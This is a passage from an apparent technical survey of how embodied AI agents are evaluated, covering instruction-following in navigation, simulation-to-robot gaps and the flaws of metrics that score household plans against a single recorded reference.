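Uni-NaVid has the highest success rate of the four models on RxR-CE, a standard simulated benchmark, but its actions hardly change when the instruction changes. The two reference routes always differ within four actions, so an agent that takes the same actions for both instructions can match at most one route.

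This result is serious but limited. The success rates come from the ordinary benchmark, not from the forks. Some of the recombined instructions may read oddly at the join, and an agent that takes a wrong first step might recover later. Four models are also too few to establish how success and use of the instruction are related in general. Still, a model can top a success ranking while the instruction has little influence on what it does at a junction. Comparing its path with the reference wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because the usual test doesn't bring the agent back to the same junction with an instruction for the other branch. Changing only the instruction tests whether the agent uses it, much as a blind baseline tests whether questions about a video can be answered without the video.

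*Mine Odyssey* checks part of the route in a simpler way. Its agents earn credit for visiting the named places only in order, so an agent earns nothing by going straight to the last one. It can still take any route between one place and the next.

### From the simulator to a real robot

The first system for R2R, in 2018, succeeded in about 20% of simulated episodes in unfamiliar buildings. By July 2026, Wang and colleagues had reported 85%, which is close to human performance. Those agents jump from one viewpoint to the next. Success rates are lower in the continuous version, VLN-CE, where an agent has to travel the distance in between.

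Wang and colleagues ran two strong VLN-CE systems on a wheeled robot in ten places, including a library, a café, homes and a garden. CLASH chooses a target point, and a separate controller drives the robot there. JanusVLN turns camera images directly into small movements. Each system attempted the same 100 instructions once.

| | JanusVLN | CLASH |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in simulation | 61% | 66% |
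| Success rate on the robot | 22% | 51% |
| – 70 step-by-step instructions | 21% | 63% |
| – 20 instructions that state only an intention | 25% | 35% |
| – 10 instructions that require turning back | 20% | 0% |
| Oracle success rate on the robot | 27% | 67% |
| Strict success rate on the robot | 17% | 37% |
| Episodes with a collision | 51% | 7% |

The large drops from simulation to reality for both systems don't compare like with like, because thirty of the real instructions were of harder kinds, such as "I'm feeling tired. Take me to the bed". The row for step-by-step instructions is calculated from the other figures. On those instructions, CLASH succeeded 63% of the time, near its simulated 66%, while JanusVLN fell from 61% to 21%. The gap between the two systems was five points in simulation and 41 or 42 points on the robot with comparable instructions.

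Collisions account for much of that. Some simulators let an agent slide along an obstacle after hitting it, whereas the real-world test ended an episode at the first collision. JanusVLN lost 51 episodes this way. If none of those counted as successes, JanusVLN succeeded in 22 of its other 49 episodes (45%), and CLASH succeeded in 51 of its 93 episodes without a collision (55%). This comparison is rough because the episodes with collisions may have been harder. CLASH also used a panoramic camera and a laser scanner, while JanusVLN had only a single forward view, so Wang and colleagues warn against crediting the whole difference to software design.

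CLASH's oracle success rate is 16 points above its success rate, so in 16 episodes it came within 3 metres of the goal but did not stop there. This was common when the instructions gave no clear cue to stop, and the robot would keep going until it ran out of steps.

CLASH's strict success rate is lower still, because Wang and colleagues also required the robot's stopping place to fit the instruction. If a robot is told to stop once it is out of the door but stops inside the room, 2 metres from the goal, the ordinary success rate still counts a success. Of CLASH's 51 successes, 14 failed the stricter check. The 3-metre threshold probably inflates simulated scores in the same way, but simulators rarely have a rule for deciding whether a stopping place makes sense.

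Each system tried each of the 100 instructions once, so the success rates have a standard error of 4 or 5 points and the gap between the two systems is real. The figures for turning back are not reliable because they are only two successes out of ten against none.

Collisions are the easiest of these failures to add to a simulated benchmark, and *VLNVerse* already reports the number per step. Wang and colleagues instead report the share of episodes with at least one collision. A robot that scrapes a wall once in each of its 100-step journeys has a collision rate of 1% by the first definition and 100% by the second.

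## How should a plan be scored when several plans would work?

A navigation instruction usually describes one route, so it makes sense to compare an agent's path with a reference path. The goal of a household chore rarely fixes the order of the steps. *Core Challenges in Embodied Vision-Language Planning* (Francis, Kitamura and colleagues, 2021) gives each planning problem a set of possible solutions, which includes any physically possible sequence of actions that completes the task.

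To make tea, somebody must fill the kettle before boiling it and pour the water last. The teabag can go into the cup at any point before that, so three of the 24 orders of the four steps work. The number of workable orders grows quickly as plans get longer. Somebody doing two independent jobs of five steps each can interleave them in 252 ways, but a video shows only one.

### Comparing a plan with one recording

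Chang, Huang and colleagues introduced the usual task and its metrics in *Procedure Planning in Instructional Videos* (2019). A model gets a short clip of the starting state and another of the goal, and it must name a fixed number of actions that lead from one to the other. The test videos come from CrossTask, a collection of 2,750 videos of 18 tasks such as making pancakes and changing a tyre, with 105 possible actions. Three metrics compare the model's plan with the recorded one:

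- Exact-sequence success is 1 if every step is the same as the recorded step in that position, and 0 otherwise.
- Position accuracy is the share of positions that hold the recorded action.
- Set overlap, which papers call mIoU (mean intersection over union), is the number of distinct actions that appear in both plans divided by the number that appear in either, averaged over all plans.

A fourth metric is the edit distance between the model's list and the recorded one. SED uses edit distance for routes. Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video, uses it for long-term action anticipation, in which a model predicts the next 20 actions. The output has the same form as a plan, though the model gets no goal. Ego4D counts a swap of two neighbouring actions as one edit, divides the total by 20, and keeps the best score from five predictions.

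Suppose the recording shows the woman filling the kettle, boiling it, putting a teabag in the cup and pouring.

| Plan | Makes tea? | Exact success | Position accuracy | Set overlap | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill, boil, teabag, pour (recorded) | Yes | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Teabag, fill, boil, pour | Yes | 0 | 25% | 100% | 2 |
| Fill, teabag, boil, pour | Yes | 0 | 50% | 100% | 1 |
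| Boil, fill, teabag, pour | No | 0 | 50% | 100% | 1 |

The plan that boils an empty kettle gets the same scores as a workable plan on all four metrics. On position accuracy and edit distance, it also scores better than the plan that starts with the teabag. Set overlap gives all four plans the same score because it ignores order. It also ignores repetition, so if the recording shows somebody dipping and frying two slices of French toast, one after the other, a plan to dip once and fry three times has an overlap of 100%.

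Chang and colleagues used exact matching because they had no simulator in which to run the plans. They considered it a reasonable approximation, since a short plan of fixed length leaves little room for variation. This reasoning holds better for three steps than for ten, but even the four-step tea example has three workable orders.

More recent benchmarks still compare plans with a single reference. *EmbodiedBrain* (2025) describes one where a language model matches the predicted steps to the reference steps. The first F1 score counts matched steps in any order, and the second counts the longest series of matched steps in the same order in both plans. All three reordered tea plans get 1 on the first score and 0.75 on the second. Another language model, Qwen3-30B, wrote the reference plans, so a high score shows that a plan resembles what that model would write.

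### An overlap score that depends on the batch size

Wang, Wu and colleagues point out in *PDPP* (2023) that earlier programs merged the predicted actions for each batch of test questions into one set and the recorded actions into another, then measured the overlap. A predicted action that is wrong for its own question can then match a recorded action from a different question.

If a batch has one question about tea and one about an omelette, and a model swaps their steps, the overlap for each question is 0. Merging the steps across the batch makes the predicted and correct sets identical, so the batch scores 100%. If the whole dataset formed one batch, almost any action the model named would count as correct.

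Wang, Wu and colleagues measured the effect by scoring the same trained models with different batch sizes. These are their results on CrossTask, in per cent.

| Batch size | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.6 | 65.1 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| 4 | 75.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| 8 | 79.7 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 80.9 |
| 16 | 80.5 | 82.3 | 81.4 | 78.6 |

For three-step plans, a larger batch raises the same model's score by 14 points. The increase isn't steady, so no simple correction can convert scores from one batch size to another. Batch size may also explain an odd result from Chang and colleagues. When plans went from three steps to four, their model's exact success fell from 12.2% to 6.0%, but its overlap rose from 47.5% to 48.5%. In the table, overlap rises between three and four steps with batches of 4, 8 or 16, but falls when each question is scored alone.

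*PDPP* proposes calculating the overlap for each plan separately and then averaging. *Open-Event Procedure Planning in Instructional Videos* (2024) does this, and *Human Action Anticipation* (2024), a survey, defines the metric that way. *Masked Temporal Interpolation Diffusion for Procedure Planning in Instructional Videos* (2025) also adopts it, but its main table still contains older batch-based scores, so the overlap figures for PDPP and P3IV, a model from 2022, aren't comparable. The table lists P3IV with an overlap of 73.9% and a success rate of 23.3%, and PDPP with an overlap of 66.6% and a success rate of 37.2%.

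The problem persists in *ViterbiPlanNet*, which retrained several earlier models and scored them all with one program. There, PDPP's success rate is 36.7%, close to the original 37.2%, but its overlap is 83.2% instead of 66.6%. The formula printed in the paper is stricter and compares the plans position by position. Under that formula, a plan's overlap can't be higher than its position accuracy, and PDPP's average position accuracy is only 62.0%, so something else must have produced the 83.2%. That figure is closer to PDPP's own result with batches of 16. Overlap scores are therefore safe to compare only when the same program produced them.

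### When is a mismatch a mistake?

Exact success gives zero to both an impossible plan and a workable plan that nobody recorded, so a low success rate is hard to interpret. On three-step CrossTask plans, *ViterbiPlanNet* reports 38.5% for its own small trained model and 29.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received examples from the training data but no further training. The gap in overlap is only 2.4 points. The paper concludes that prompting alone is not enough for this kind of reasoning.

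Another explanation is that the trained model has learned the order in which people in these videos usually work. Training it with a graph of how often each action follows another in the training videos raised its exact success by 6.0 points, but its position accuracy by only 2.4 and its overlap by 1.4. Some of that gain may come from avoiding impossible orders, and some from matching people's habits. Putting the graph into the prompt of another language model, Qwen3-30B, didn't help, so the untrained models may lack more than knowledge of the usual order. Without running the plans, it's impossible to tell how many of Gemini's mismatches would have worked.

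One partial remedy is to compare a model's plans with several recorded plans that share a start and a goal. *P3IV* (2022) was the first work in this field to evaluate how well a model captures the uncertainty in a plan. Zhou and colleagues use the same approach. They draw 1,500 plans from their model and calculate two scores. Mode precision measures how many of the model's plans match a recorded one, and mode recall measures how many of the recorded plans the model produces.

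| CrossTask | Precision, 3 steps | Recall, 3 steps | Precision, 6 steps | Recall, 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed plan | 52.8% | 31.7% | 18.7% | 4.6% |
| Sampled plans | 56.2% | 47.3% | 23.0% | 35.0% |

The model that offers one plan misses most of the ways people did the task, especially when the plan is long. On COIN, a larger collection, this model did better on both scores, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to COIN's shorter action sequences. This scoring method still rejects a workable order that nobody filmed.

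### Recording which steps must come first

A benchmark builder can record only the ordering constraints instead of listing every workable order. In a step-order graph, each step is a node, and an arrow from one step to another means the first must come before the second. The graph for tea has arrows from filling to boiling, from boiling to pouring, and from adding the teabag to pouring. An order is valid if it respects every arrow, so the valid orders are exactly the three that work.

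*Robobench* (2025) uses such graphs to score robot plans, which average about seven steps. Annotators draw the graph for each task, and a model judge gives the plan two marks, each out of ten. For step correctness, the judge checks how many of the reference steps appear in the plan with the right skill, object and settings. For task completion, it looks at a picture of the starting scene and works through the plan step by step, checking whether each action is possible and which required states the plan reaches. The final score is the sum of the two marks divided by 20.

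All three workable tea plans should get full marks. Suppose the required states are a full kettle, boiling water, a teabag in the cup and finished tea. The plan that boils the empty kettle gets 10 out of 10 for its steps but 5 out of 10 for completion, because it never produces boiling water or tea. Its final score is 0.75, lower than the workable plans' 1 but high for a plan that fails.

These scores correlated at 0.83 with human judgments, compared with 0.73 for a model judge that rated plans by general criteria. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the graph method, because the annotators also consulted the dependency graphs when judging whether a plan would work.

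In the paper, four models also judged the same 200 plans. Their average scores had a reliability of 0.948 for step correctness and 0.854 for task completion, where 1 is perfect agreement. The completion figure implies a reliability of about 0.59 for a single judge. The claim that the method hardly depends on the judge therefore holds much better for matching steps than for deciding whether a plan would work.

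GPT-5.4 scored 73.7 out of 100 on planning without images and 70.9 with them, so common sense is apparently enough to write most of these plans. Images did help when the instruction only implied the goal, raising the score from 38.5 to 50.8. The paper includes this no-image baseline to show that the benchmark requires vision, but the results support that mainly for other tasks, such as perception, where the model scored 27.1 without images and 56.2 with them.

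The human score for planning is also hard to interpret. The paper presents it as an upper bound, but it is only 54.5, and 14 of the 18 models score higher. According to the paper, people judged plans instead of writing them, so the score may not measure how well people plan.

Errors in the graph can raise or lower scores. In a sample of 30 tasks, deleting 5% of the reference steps raised GPT-5's score from 66.6 to 75.0, because there was less to complete. Changing 10% of the steps instead lowered it to 60.0.

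### Checking the goal and the rules

A program can replace the judge if the task has exact states and rules. ALFRED, the benchmark of household chores, checks the final state of the simulated home against a list of goal conditions, so an agent doesn't have to repeat the recorded actions. Task success is 1 if all the conditions hold, and goal-condition success is the share that hold.

For tea, the conditions might be that the cup contains a teabag, that it contains water, and that the water is hot. All three workable orders get full marks on both metrics. The plan that boils an empty kettle ends with a teabag in cold water, which meets two of the three conditions, so its task success is 0 and its goal-condition success is 67%. Partial credit distinguishes an agent that nearly finished from one that never started, but it can also inflate a score when some conditions are easy or already hold.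 If the teabag had been in the cup from the beginning, an agent that did nothing would get a goal-condition success of 33%.

Goal conditions test only the result, but a rule checker can also examine the steps. In *DualWorldBench* (2026), models plan deliveries. One score is the average share of the task that a plan completes. The stricter success rate also requires the plan to obey the rules, so a plan fails if it uses an invalid action, names a wrong place, exceeds the carrying capacity or delivers something before picking it up. Five models produced the following results on 189 tasks with text and images.

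| Model | Average completion | Complete and within the rules | Violations per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.4% | 94.2% | 0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 93.4% | 61.4% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.5% | 51.3% | 8.8 |

The five models score within seven points of one another on completion but up to 49 points apart on strict success. Claude Opus 5 completes nearly all of the work on average, yet almost half of its plans break a rule or leave something out.

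The number of violations measures something different. Assuming successful plans contain none, Opus 5 has about 18 violations per failed plan and GPT-5.4 Mini about four. Eighteen violations in one plan probably come from one repeated misunderstanding, such as naming places the wrong way. A small model like Qwen3-VL-8B is also unlikely to be much better than Opus 5 at planning in general, so the strict score may depend heavily on following the benchmark's conventions. Following them matters more if a machine must carry out the plan exactly as written than if a person will read it.

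### Running the plan

The most direct test is to carry out the plan. *EmbodiedBrain* introduced VLM-PlanSim-99, a set of 99 household tasks in the simulator AI2-THOR, such as rinsing a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. The model writes a plan from the goal and pictures of the room, a program translates the plan into the simulator's commands, and the simulator runs them. The main metric is the share of tasks that succeed. People wrote a reference plan for each task and ran it in the simulator, which shows that every task is possible.

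*EmbodiedMind* (2026), which also uses this test, reports an average plan length of 10.73 steps and a maximum of 25. Small error rates add up over plans this long. If each step independently succeeds 95% of the time, a plan of average length succeeds only 58% of the time. Reporting where each plan first failed would therefore be more informative than reporting the success rate alone.

The gap between similarity to a reference and success in execution is hard to measure. *EmbodiedBrain* tests models both ways, but the reference comparison draws on real robot data as well as simulated homes, while the execution test uses its own 99 tasks. The difference between a model's two scores would therefore reflect the tasks as well as the metrics. On *DualWorldBench*, the 43-point gap for Opus 5 is between completion and strict success on the same plans, but neither score uses a reference plan. *Robobench*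 finds correlations of up to 0.88 between some of its scores and the success of robot-control models in simulation, but those scores cover perception, affordances (where and how to handle objects) and failure analysis, not planning. A clean test would score the same plans by exact matching, position accuracy and overlap, then run all of them.

Simulators also take time to set up and require repeated runs, which *RynnUnify* (2026) gives as a reason to do without them. In its test, a model writes each subtask and generates a video of the result. The evaluation then checks whether the videos show progress, respect the dependencies between steps and look physically plausible. The goal and the required visual evidence come from a recorded demonstration, but other valid orders can pass. Because the same model writes the plan and generates the videos, a model that overlooks the empty kettle may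 also generate a video of it steaming, and only the plausibility check could catch the mistake.

### What a successful run can hide

A goal check at the end of a run can give full marks to a dangerous or wasteful plan. A robot might leave the kettle switched on, carry boiling water past a child, or fill and empty the kettle three times, and still produce the same cup of tea. A benchmark can penalise extra steps by weighting success by the length of the plan, as SPL does for routes. Benchmarks for planning from instructional video can't measure this waste because they fix the number of steps in advance.

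Checking safety requires rules that apply throughout the run, such as never switching on an empty kettle or never pouring while somebody is within reach. A program can check these rules after every action, but somebody has to think of them first. An average can also hide a serious violation. A plan that scalds a child in one run out of a hundred still has a success rate of at least 99% if the tea gets made in the other 99. Reporting the number of unsafe runs separately is better than subtracting a few points from the success rate.

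The simulator can also be wrong. If its kettle gets hot when switched on, even if it's empty, the plan that boils the kettle before filling it will pass. A good plan can fail because the simulator has no command for one of its steps. VLM-PlanSim-99 accepts 11 kinds of manipulation and one kind of navigation, so a plan can't include asking the owner where the tea is.

The program that translates the plan can introduce errors. In VLM-PlanSim-99, it uses a language model and several other methods to identify the object each step refers to. It may choose the wrong object and make a sound plan fail, or repair a vague plan so that it succeeds. Running the human-written plans through the same program would show how often it causes a failure, but not how often it lets a bad plan succeed.
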